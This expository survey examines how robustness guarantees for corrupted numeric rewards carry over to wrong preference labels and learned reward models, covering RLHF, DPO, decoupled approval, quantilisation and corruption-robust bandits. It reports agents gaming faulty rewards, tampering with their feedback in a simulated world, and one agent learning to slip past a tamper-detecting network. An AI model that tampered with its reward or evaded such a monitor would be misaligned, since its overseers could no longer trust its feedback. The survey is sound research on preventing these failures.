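# Corrupted rewards in reinforcement learning and wrong labels in preference data: which robustness guarantees carry over to learned reward models

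## How rewards and preference labels are used in training, and how they go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, using a number, the reward, that measures how well it did. The designers of a game-playing program can often compute the reward exactly from the game's score. No formula measures how good a chatbot's written answer is, so its designers collect comparisons instead. A person, or another AI system acting as judge, reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. A network trained on many such labels, the reward model, then computes the chatbot's reward.

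Numeric rewards and preference labels can both be wrong. Sensors fail, programmers write scoring rules that reward the wrong behaviour, tired annotators click on the wrong answer, and occasionally someone with an interest in the outcome changes the labels on purpose. Researchers have studied wrong numeric rewards mainly in reinforcement learning theory and wrong preference labels mainly in work on language models, with different assumptions and measures of success. In both cases, the true reward is what the designers want the program to maximise, and the observed reward is the signal the learner receives, which may be wrong. Reward corruption is any difference between the two other than zero-mean noise, which is error that cancels out on average.

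### Policies, regret and the suboptimality gap

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action (Bista, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*, an open textbook). A policy is a rule for choosing actions that gives each action a probability in every state.

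*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, uses a thermostat as an example of reinforcement learning. The state is the room temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. One reasonable policy turns the heater on below 70 degrees and off above it. The learner is trained to maximize the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less, so a good policy may give up some reward now to get more later. For example, a drone that serves users on the ground loses reward while it flies to recharge, but it loses far more if its battery runs out.

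The setting is simpler for language models. The state is a prompt, the action is a complete answer, and the model receives one reward for the whole answer. In the standard setup, the answer does not affect the next prompt. Theorists call this one-step version a bandit problem. Lambert points out that the reward is a fixed part of the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, whereas language model developers train a reward model to provide it.

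Two quantities measure how badly a learner does. Regret adds up the true reward lost, over all rounds, compared with the best policy. If the best policy earns 1 per round and the learner earns 0.9 for a thousand rounds, the regret is 100. The suboptimality gap looks only at the policy that comes out at the end. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, write it as

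J(π†) − J(π̂),

where J is the expected true reward of a policy, π̂ is the learned policy and π† is a comparison policy, which need not be the best one. Both quantities count true reward, although the learner sees only the observed kind.

Regret is used for online learning, in which the learner repeatedly acts and receives feedback, while the suboptimality gap is used for learning from a fixed dataset, also called offline learning. The difference matters a good deal when feedback is unreliable, because an online learner can retry a doubtful action to gather more evidence and an offline learner cannot.

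Training on preferences mixes the two. The labels usually form a fixed dataset, but the policy keeps producing new outputs, which the reward model scores. These scores add no information about the true reward. Developers who can afford it reduce the problem by collecting labels in rounds, on outputs from the latest version of their model. Lambert mentions 14 such rounds for Meta's Llama 2.

### From comparisons to scores

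To turn comparisons into scores, researchers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two outputs, and their difference is the reward gap, or margin. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the model predicts that a judge picks A 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, since the prediction depends only on the gap.

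The curve flattens as the gap grows. Its slope is 0.25 at a gap of 0, about 0.10 at a gap of 2 and under 0.02 at a gap of 4. On the flat part, a large change in the gap hardly changes the labels, so they carry little information about its size. Theorems on preference learning therefore tend to contain the minimum slope, γ, taken over the gaps that the theorem allows. It often appears as a divisor, and a small γ then makes the guarantee weak.

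A label that goes against the higher score is not necessarily an error. In the example above, 27% of labels favour B even if every judge is careful. Label errors come on top of that. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, separate the two stages: a person forms a preference according to Bradley-Terry, and then distraction or tampering may reverse the record. If p is the probability that a clean label favours A, and ρ is the flip rate, the observed probability is

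(1 − ρ)p + ρ(1 − p).

With p = 0.73 and ρ = 0.2, the observed share of labels for A falls to 0.64. A learner that treats this share as p still ranks the two outputs in the right order, but it infers a gap of 0.57 where the true gap is 1.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with one extra layer that produces a single number. Its parameters come from minimising, over all labelled pairs, the average of

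−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where x is the prompt, y_w the output that the label marks as preferred and y_l the other one. Suppose the model already scores one output 4 points above the other. A correct label then adds a loss of 0.018 and barely moves the parameters, while a flipped label adds 4.018 and pulls about 55 times as hard in the opposite direction. Wrong labels on clear-cut pairs are thus the most disruptive ones, pair for pair.

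### From scores to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes the trained reward model and adjusts the policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The reference policy π_ref is the language model before this stage of training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from π_ref. It is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the new policy and its probability under π_ref. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the policy close to the outputs on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

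The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Errors in the score go into the exponent. If β is 0.1 and the reward model overrates one output by 0.5, that output becomes e^5, or about 148, times too likely relative to the other outputs. With β at 1 the factor is only 1.6. A strong penalty thus limits the damage from a faulty reward model, but it also limits what the policy can gain from a good one.

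Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula above for the reward and obtained

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over all possible answers. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except the policy and the reference:

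−log σ( β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) ).

Developers can minimise the DPO loss on the fixed dataset like any other classification loss, without sampling new outputs. The log ratios still contain an implicit reward, so a flipped label does the same kind of harm as before, by widening the reward gap in favour of the worse answer. DPO has no later stage in which a policy is trained to produce new outputs that score highly. Lambert judges DPO slightly weaker than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons but far simpler to run, which keeps it in wide use.

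Preference training is now one of several training stages. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's output, for example whether a mathematical answer is right. The last stage of DeepSeek's R1 recipe combined such checks with reward models trained on preference labels. A single training run can therefore contain both numeric rewards and preference labels, each with its own errors.

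### Who makes the errors

Any theorem about wrong feedback begins with an assumption about how the errors arise. The table sets out the six assumptions in common use.

| Corruption model | Who chooses the errors | What that party can see | Does more data average the errors out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-mean noise on rewards | Chance | Nothing | Yes |
| Random flips at rate ρ | Chance, at the same rate for every label | Nothing | The order of two outputs comes out right if ρ is below one half; the size of the gap does so only if the learner corrects for ρ |
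| Instance-dependent noise | Chance, at a rate that varies with the example | The example | Only where the flip probability stays below one half, and then with distorted gaps unless the learner corrects for it |
| Adversary with contamination fraction ε | An opponent | The whole dataset | No: the number of altered records grows with the dataset |
| Adversary with corruption budget C | An opponent, round by round | A strong adversary sees the learner's choice and the true feedback; a weak one decides before the choice | Per round, yes, if C stays fixed; the total loss remains |
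| Reward that is always wrong in certain states | Nobody in particular: a faulty sensor, rule or judge | The state | No: every visit returns the same wrong value |

Zero-mean noise is the harmless baseline because its errors tend to average out. If a thermometer errs at random in both directions, averaging a hundred readings cuts the typical error to a tenth of a single reading's. Preference labels flipped at random at a constant rate come close to this baseline. Zhou and colleagues note that whoever collects the labels can deliberately flip some of them to protect annotators' privacy, at a rate they choose and therefore know.

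Ordinary annotation is unlikely to produce wrong labels at a constant rate. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes noise in preference data as typically instance-dependent, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. Xu and colleagues let the probability of a flipped label depend on the length of the two answers, how predictable the text is to a language model, and the reward gap. Long answers tire the reader, and answers with similar rewards are hard to tell apart.

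How much flipped labels matter depends on whether the flip probability ever exceeds one half. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates a mild case. Its labels record which of two comparisons shows the stronger preference, and they flip more often when the two are nearly equal in strength. Under this kind of Bradley-Terry rule, the flip probability approaches one half for near-ties, but the correct label is still more likely. If annotators misread some kind of answer more than half the time, though, most labels for those answers are wrong, and more data increases the learner's confidence in the wrong preference.

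Assuming an adversary means assuming the worst case, so it covers attacks as well as accidents that nobody knows how to model. Zhou and colleagues allow the adversary to inspect the dataset and then set the labels of up to a fixed share of the pairs, at most half. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, 2024) also lets the adversary alter the behaviour being compared. When the corrupted share ε is 0.05, a dataset of 10,000 pairs contains 500 bad ones, and a dataset of a million contains 50,000.

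The budget C is the online counterpart. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies a learner that picks two actions in each round and receives a preference label for them. An adversary sees both actions and the true label before deciding whether to flip it, and can flip at most C labels. With numeric rewards, a budget can mean either the summed size of all changes or the number of rounds with a change. For labels the two are equal, because every flip has size 1. The average loss per round shrinks toward zero if C stays at 100 while the learner plays a million rounds, but not if the adversary controls 5% of the rounds however long the learning lasts, because C then grows with the data.

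Rewards can be consistently wrong in certain states without an adversary tampering with them. For example, a thermostat whose sensor sits next to the radiator keeps reading 70 degrees in a cold room. AI judges can fail similarly, for example by favouring longer answers regardless of content. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are "high-noise and low-bias" and AI labels are "low-noise and high-bias". Replacing annotators with an AI judge may therefore lower the measured disagreement while shifting the errors to a type in the table that more data does not fix.

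Training a reward model can also move errors from one row to another. Suppose annotators flip labels at random, and the resulting reward model overrates a certain kind of answer. The model gives the same answer the same score each time, so the policy trains on a reward that is always wrong in certain states, even though the label errors were random.

For this reason, a guarantee proved under one row of the table applies to another row only if a separate argument connects them. An adversary who may alter a share ε of the labels could reproduce any smaller set of random flips, so a bound against the adversary also covers those flips, though usually loosely. A bound proved only for random flips does not cover the adversary. For a learned reward model, a guarantee has to carry over from the labels to the scores and then from the scores to the policy, and the question is which of the known guarantees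 do.

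## Theory: rewards that are systematically wrong in some states

More data does not correct a reward that is always wrong in certain states. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formally models such errors and shows when a learner can still do well.

### The corrupt reward MDP

Their corrupt reward Markov decision process is an ordinary Markov decision process with a corruption function added. Let R(s) be the true reward in state s, a number between 0 and 1. The corruption function f_s turns it into the observed reward:

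R̂(s) = f_s(R(s)).

In an honest state, f_s leaves the reward unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, where f_s turns every true reward into 1, and the robot learns to stand there. In another, a program trained on a boat-racing game learned to score highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race. The first problem comes from a broken sensor and the second from a badly chosen scoring rule, but the model represents both only as a difference between R and R̂.

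The corruption function stays fixed over time. The learner knows which state it is in and what reward it observes, but not R or f. It knows only that its environment belongs to some class of possible environments. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by worst-case regret, the largest regret the learner could suffer in any environment of the class.

### Without assumptions, no learner succeeds

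Everitt and colleagues prove that if the class contains every possible reward function and every possible corruption function, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. The true reward in the mirror image is 1 − R(s), and its corruption function is f⁻_s(x) = f_s(1 − x). Its observed reward is therefore

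f⁻_s(1 − R(s)) = f_s(R(s)),

which is the same as in the original. A learner receives identical observations in both environments, so it behaves identically in both.

Let G be the true reward that the learner earns over t rounds in the original environment, and let M and m be the most and the least that any policy can earn there. In the mirror image the learner earns t − G. The best policy there is the one that was worst before, and it earns t − m. The two regrets are

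- M − G in the original, and
- (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror image.

They add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Applying this to the environment with the largest M − m gives the theorem.

For example, suppose the house robot can earn a true reward of 1 per round in either the shower or the kitchen, and 0 in the other room. If it spends 1,000 rounds in the shower, its regret is 0 if the shower is the rewarding room and 1,000 if the kitchen is. Splitting the time evenly gives a regret of 500 in both cases, and no strategy has a worst-case regret below 500. More data would not help, because the same argument holds for any number of rounds.

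Everitt and colleagues do not find the result surprising, because if every corruption function is possible, the observed reward has no connection with the true one. Any positive result must therefore rest on an assumption about how the two rewards are related.

### A few corrupt states can be enough

The paper's main assumption limits the number of corrupt states. The designers have made some states safe, such as those in which a robot is back in the laboratory, and at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues considered limiting the size of the error instead, but their own examples would violate such a limit. In the shower example, the observed reward is at its maximum when the true reward is close to zero.

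They also make the environment easy. The agent can reach any state from any other and can stay in any state. High rewards are common. At least half of the risky states have a true reward of 1/2 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on. This rules out the hopeless case in which the only good state is corrupt and looks worthless.

Two idealised agents still fail under these assumptions. One maximises the observed reward. The other is Bayesian: it starts with a probability for each environment in the class, updates these probabilities as it observes rewards, and maximises the expected true reward. It treats the observed reward purely as evidence and would avoid a state that it believed to be corrupt. Everitt and colleagues construct a class with at most two corrupt states in which both agents have a worst-case regret per round of

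1 − 1/n,

where n is the number of risky states.

For example, suppose ten states have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1.0. After visiting them all, the Bayesian agent settles permanently on one. Suppose it treats the highest values as likely corrupt and picks the state with observed reward 0.8. The class contains an environment with the same observed rewards in which that state's true reward is 0.1 and the state with observed reward 0.1 has a true reward of 1. Only those two states are corrupt, but the agent loses 0.9 per round. The same construction with 100 states gives a loss of 0.99 per round, although 98 of them have uncorrupted rewards.

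Reasoning about corruption does not help here. The agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, and each state keeps returning the same number, so no further observation could change the agent's mind. However, this result concerns the worst case. The Bayesian agent does as well as any agent could when results are averaged over its own starting probabilities, so it fails in environments to which it gave too little weight. The theorem also requires the agent to have a single favourite, which is true for almost all starting probabilities.

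### Decoupled feedback

Everitt and colleagues consider decoupled feedback the most promising solution. In their model, an agent in state s receives a report on the reward of a randomly chosen state, which may be a different one. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask a person whether standing in the shower is useful. Reports received in an honest state are correct, whichever state they describe, but reports received in a corrupt state may be wrong. At most q states are corrupt.

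The paper illustrates this with two states whose true rewards are either 0 or 1, at most one of them corrupt.

| Feedback | Report received in state 1 | Report received in state 2 | True rewards still possible (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

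With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both states to be corrupt. It cannot tell whether state 1 is worse than state 2 or equally good. With decoupled feedback, any answer other than (0, 1) would require a false report from both states, which the assumption rules out.

The two states' reports happened to agree. If they had disagreed, the agent would have known that one state was corrupt but not which, and it would have needed a report from a third. In general, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's reward by observing it from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states. In the second case, at most q of the reports are wrong, so most are correct. If q is five, eleven states are enough.

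If every state meets this condition, the agent learns the whole true reward function in finite expected time, and regret per round goes to zero for the Bayesian agent that failed earlier. The proof relies on the agent exploring at random, so its time bound is very large, exceeding 10^19 steps for 100 states, four actions and a longest expected journey of ten steps. A sensible exploration strategy could be far quicker, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

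Everitt and colleagues then ask which sources of data could meet the condition. Ordinary reinforcement learning can do so only if nothing is corrupt. Stories about good and bad conduct could meet it, because an agent can hear about almost any situation from almost anywhere. Careful human evaluations that the agent receives in the laboratory could too. Inferring the reward from a supervisor's actions is a borderline case, because the agent sees only what the supervisor does in the current state. In one example, the agent misreads those actions in one of two states and cannot distinguish a supervisor who wants to stay there from one who is trying to leave and often fails. If the agent considers corruption the less likely explanation, it stays in the wrong state permanently.

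The majority vote fails if the error depends on what is being judged. A supervisor who overrates some kind of behaviour will overrate it from every state, so eleven reports will agree on the wrong value. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that misjudgements by supervisors call for different assumptions. Wrong preference labels often have this problem. For example, an annotator's bias towards long answers depends on the answers, not on the model's state when it receives the label.

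Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, turned decoupling into a training method for neural networks. They use an extension of the model from *REALab* (2020), in which the agent sends a query and receives feedback on it. The feedback is a supervisor's approval of an action, with its long-term consequences already taken into account. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, a, and receives approval only for the other, k. The policy parameters then move in proportion to

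(approval of k + offset) · ∇ log π(k | s),

where the offset is whatever tampering has added to the feedback, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in parameter space that makes k more likely. The offset depends on a but not on k, so its average effect is the average offset times the average of ∇ log π(k | s). The latter is zero, because the probabilities of all actions must always sum to one.

Suppose pressing a button adds 10 to all feedback. An ordinary learner receives the extra 10 whenever it presses the button, so it learns to press it. A decoupled learner receives the extra 10 equally often whichever action it asks about, so the bonus gives it no reason to prefer the button.

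Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world in which an agent collects apples. The distance between two movable blocks stores the feedback, so the agent can tamper with the feedback by pushing the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning on observed rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
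| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard reinforcement learning on true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupling reduced tampering from 18% to 6%, the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. Most of the improvement over standard training had already come from using approval, which the agent maximises one step at a time without planning ahead to tamper. In a second pair of agents, based on a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so this supervisor made hardly any mistakes. The guarantee also requires tampering to shift the feedback on every query by the same amount, so it does not cover a fault that inflates the approval of one particular action.

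### Quantilisation

Randomness can still help where no such reports are available. The Bayesian agent does badly because it commits to one state, which may be the corrupt one. Everitt and colleagues' quantilising agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there.

Its regret bound takes only a few steps to derive. Let |S| be the number of states, all of them risky, and let p = q/|S| be the largest share that may be corrupt. Because high rewards are common, at least (1 − δ)|S| states are on the list. At most q of these are corrupt, so the agent picks a corrupt one with probability at most p/(1 − δ). In the worst case it then earns nothing. Otherwise it earns at least δ per round, which makes its expected true reward at least

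δ · (1 − p/(1 − δ)).

A high threshold brings more reward from an honest state but shortens the list, so that corrupt states make up more of it. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − δ = √p. Substituting this value gives an expected reward of at least (1 − √p)². Since no policy can earn more than 1 per round, the regret per round is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

| Share of corrupt states | Best threshold δ | Regret per round at most |
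|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.53 |

With two corrupt states out of 100, the bound is 0.26, whereas the Bayesian agent could lose 0.99. When few states are corrupt, the bound shrinks roughly with the square root of their share, so the designers must remove 99% of them to cut the bound to about a tenth of its value.

The derivation uses all the assumptions of the easy environment, and the most important is that high rewards are common. If only 2% of states have a high reward and another 2% falsely appear to, half of the states that appear to have one are corrupt. The agent must also be able to visit every state. Everitt and colleagues leave infinite state spaces as an open problem. A language model has a finite number of possible answers, but far too many to try.

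They tested the agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. They compared the agent with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, and with a softmax version of Q-learning, in which the probability of choosing an action grows exponentially with its estimated value. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

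| Learner | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

With one corrupt tile in 25, the theorem gives a recommended threshold of 0.8 and a guaranteed reward of 0.64. The quantilising agent beat 0.64 with four goal tiles but fell far short of it with one. The guarantee assumes that at least a fifth of the tiles (five here) are worth 0.8 or more, which is nearly true with four goal tiles but not with one. Results also varied widely between runs, because each run depends largely on a single draw. With four goal tiles, the observed reward was about 0.92 for both Q-learning and the quantilising agent, so a designer who monitored only observed reward would not have noticed a problem.

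Softmax did little better than plain Q-learning because it randomises over actions rather than states. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one of 100 actions leads to an honest state with a reward of 0.95, and the other 99 lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Even choosing actions uniformly at random leads to the corrupt state 99% of the time. ε-greedy exploration, which usually takes the best-looking action and occasionally a random one, has the same problem. (This ε is unrelated to the contamination fraction.) Softmax and ε-greedy both lose at least about 0.94 per round. The quantilising agent picks one of the two states at random and loses 0.475 on average.

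Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) first proposed quantilisation, in a slightly different form. In her version, as summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the agent draws from the best-scoring share of a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take. An agent that draws from the top tenth takes no action with more than ten times its probability under the trusted distribution, so unforeseen harm is at most ten times as high in expectation. The KL penalty in RLHF sets no fixed cap on the probability ratio, which grows exponentially with the score.

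*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when this guarantee holds. The guarantee covers rewards that are too high for some actions. If rewards can also be too low by an unlimited amount, no guarantee remains, because large errors in opposite directions can cancel out across the trusted distribution but not within its top tenth.

Carey also tested quantilising agents in three simulated environments, with human demonstrations as the trusted distribution. In all three, they earned more true reward than agents trained to maximise the faulty reward. They clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations in only one environment, a hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward, and only when they imitated the top 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game, which was the only environment to which the guarantee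 applied.

Few real agents can collect rewards by staying in one state, so Everitt and colleagues also describe a more general version. It chooses at random among policies that earn their reward in separate sets of states, so a single corrupt state can affect the reward of at most one of them. The bound keeps its form, but δ must also account for time spent travelling between rewarding states and is often close to zero. With δ at 0.1, the regret bound cannot fall below 0.9. The agent would also have to evaluate every fixed policy, which Everitt and colleagues consider impractical. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a related problem, where the reward omits an unknown penalty.

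Staying close to trusted behaviour can keep an agent from learning the best policy when that policy is very different. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) found that methods of this type often could not both avoid exploiting the faulty reward and learn the optimal policy. The paper's own method reached optimal returns in the same tests. It builds on earlier theory about agents that judge their plans by their current reward function and so have no incentive to tamper with it.

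### Spiky corruption

A learner can also detect corrupt states if their rewards stand out from those of nearby states. Suppose the true reward changes by at most 0.1 between neighbouring states, and five states in a row have observed rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The middle state's reward differs from each neighbour's by 0.5, which is 0.4 over the limit. It also differs from each outer state's by 0.5, which is 0.3 over the two-step limit of 0.2. These four excesses add up to a total violation of 1.4, while no other state's total exceeds 0.4. Corruption is "spiky" if every corrupt state has a larger total violation than any uncorrupted state.

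The detection algorithm follows from this condition. It ranks the states by total violation and removes them from the top until the remaining rewards are consistent with the limit. It never removes an uncorrupted state. Uncorrupted states do not violate the limit among themselves, so while any violation remains, a corrupt state is still present and ranks above them. In two small gridworlds the algorithm found the corrupt states, and an ordinary reinforcement learner could then learn the best policy. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (Kang, Hsieh and Lee, 2023) relies on the same kind of smoothness against an adversary with a limited budget.

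The condition excludes some common situations. The algorithm misses errors that build up gradually over a wide region, because they violate no limit. True rewards can also change sharply between nearby states. In the 25-tile grid above, a goal tile worth 0.9 among empty tiles worth 0.1 would look much like corruption. Finally, the designers need a measure of distance under which states that are close together have similar rewards.

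Uesato and colleagues also point out that if any detector has a loophole, the agent still gains by finding it. They trained a neural network to recognise tampering in their apple-collecting world, penalised the agent for whatever the network flagged, and ended the episode when the network was confident. The network had caught all tampering by an agent trained without it, but an agent trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without ending the episode.

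## Theory: an adversary who can change a limited number of rewards

Everitt and colleagues limited the number of corrupt states. Most theory on corrupted rewards instead limits the total amount of corruption, whichever actions it affects.

### Regret bounds for a limited budget

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit. In each of T rounds, a learner chooses one of K actions, called arms, and receives a random reward between 0 and 1 whose average depends on the arm. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, added an adversary to this problem. One of their examples is a platform that chooses which advert to show and earns money when a user clicks. Bots can repeatedly trigger a competitor's advert without clicking on it, to make it look unpopular. The adversary's budget C is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change it makes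 to any arm's reward in that round.

Standard algorithms fail even when C is small. One of them, active arm elimination, tries the arms in turn and permanently drops an arm once its average reward is clearly lower than another's. If the true averages differ by Δ, dropping the worse arm takes about log(T)/Δ² tries, or roughly 350 for Δ = 0.2 and T = one million rounds. An adversary who corrupts a few hundred early rewards can therefore make the learner drop the best arm and lose reward in every remaining round.

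A learner that knows C can protect itself by waiting longer. Corruption of C can shift the average of n rewards by at most C/n, so it is enough to add C/n to the margin of error. For an unknown C, Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of the elimination algorithm side by side. Each round goes to one copy at random, and the slower copies get few rounds. A copy that gets 1% of the rounds also gets about 1% of the corruption, so its conclusions are more reliable, and when it drops an arm, all faster copies drop that arm too. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is

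K · C · Σ 1/Δ,

where the sum runs over all arms except the best. Without corruption it would be Σ 1/Δ, so C multiplies the regret.

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, turned the multiplication into an addition:

K · C + Σ 1/Δ.

Their algorithm divides the rounds into increasingly long epochs. In each epoch, it tries an arm about 1/Δ² times if that arm seemed worse by Δ in the previous epoch. It never drops an arm and ignores results from older epochs. Corruption of C_m in an epoch of N_m rounds shifts the estimates by at most about 2C_m/N_m. The next epoch, which relies on those estimates, is at most 4K times as long, so the resulting loss is of order K · C_m. The total over all epochs is of order K · C.

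The two bounds differ greatly when the arms are hard to tell apart. With ten arms, a million rounds and the hardest possible gaps, the regret without corruption is about 3,200, ignoring constants and logarithms. Under the newer bound, a budget of 300 adds 3,000. The older bound is 32,000 for a budget of 1 and exceeds a million, the largest regret possible, once the budget reaches 32.

### Uncertainty weighting

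Separate estimates for each arm are not practical when there are very many actions, or when the available actions change every round. In a linear contextual bandit, each action has a vector x of d features, and its true reward is θ·x for an unknown parameter vector θ. Whatever the learner finds out about one action then also informs it about similar ones. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, achieved a regret of order

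d√T + dC

for a known C. Earlier lower bounds show that no algorithm can improve on either term by more than logarithmic factors. The method works as follows.

1. The learner estimates θ by least squares. It also computes the uncertainty of each action, u(x) = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), where Σ is the sum of xxᵀ over past actions plus a small constant matrix. The uncertainty is high if few past actions resemble x. The learner picks the action with the highest value of predicted reward plus β · u(x), which encourages it to explore. Here β is the margin of error for θ, and it is of order √d without corruption.
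2. Changing the reward of x by c shifts the estimate of θ by up to |c| · u(x), in the same units as β. The uncertainty can be close to 1 for an unfamiliar action, so β has to grow to √d + C. The regret is at most of order β times the sum of all the uncertainties, and that sum is about √(dT). Corruption thus multiplies √T, as it did in earlier algorithms.
3. He and colleagues therefore give each observation the weight w = min(1, α/u(x)) in the least-squares estimate. A change of c now shifts the estimate by at most α|c|, and all changes together shift it by at most αC. Setting α = √d/C makes this √d, no more than the effect of ordinary noise, so β can stay at order √d.
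4. The price is slower learning from unfamiliar actions. In a round with w below 1, w · u(x) equals α, so u(x) = w · u(x)²/α. The sum of w · u(x)² over all rounds is at most about d, because the features have only d directions to learn about. The uncertainties in these rounds therefore add up to at most d/α = √d · C. Multiplying by β gives dC, and the rounds with full weight contribute d√T.

With d = 10, T = 1,000,000 rounds and C = 1,000, each term is 10,000, so the learner loses about 2% of the possible reward. The bound in which C multiplies √T would exceed a million.

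The weights depend only on the features, so the algorithm does not detect false rewards. Even an absurd reward keeps its full weight if it is for a well-explored action. The weighting only prevents a few rewards in a poorly explored direction from having a large effect. Di, He and Gu used the same idea for preference labels.

If every reward may be off by 0.01, C is 0.01 · T. With ten features, the bound then allows a loss of 0.1 per round, no matter how long learning lasts. The theorem therefore gives only a weak guarantee for a learned reward model that makes the same errors throughout training.

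### Adversaries who act before or after the choice

Lykouris et al. and Gupta et al. assume a weak adversary, who changes rewards before the learner chooses an arm but knows the probability that the learner will choose each one. He et al. allow a strong adversary, who changes rewards after the choice. A dishonest annotator who reads both answers before labelling them is in the strong adversary's position.

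*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) shows how much it matters whether the adversary acts before or after the learner chooses an arm. Suppose the adversary wants to hide the best arm by lowering its reward. A strong adversary sees the choice first, so it lowers the reward only when the learner tries that arm, which soon becomes rare. A weak adversary does not know when the learner will try the arm, so it has to lower the reward in all T rounds. Choosing arms at random protects the learner only from the weak adversary, because the strong one sees which arm was drawn. The table gives the part of the regret bound that comes from corruption.

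| Adversary | Budget known | Budget unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | C | C |
| Strong | K · C | K · C² |

The factor K is unavoidable. A strong adversary could have corrupted the rewards from the first C tries of any one arm, so a learner must try an arm more than C times to rule it out. Doing this for K arms takes about K · C rounds.

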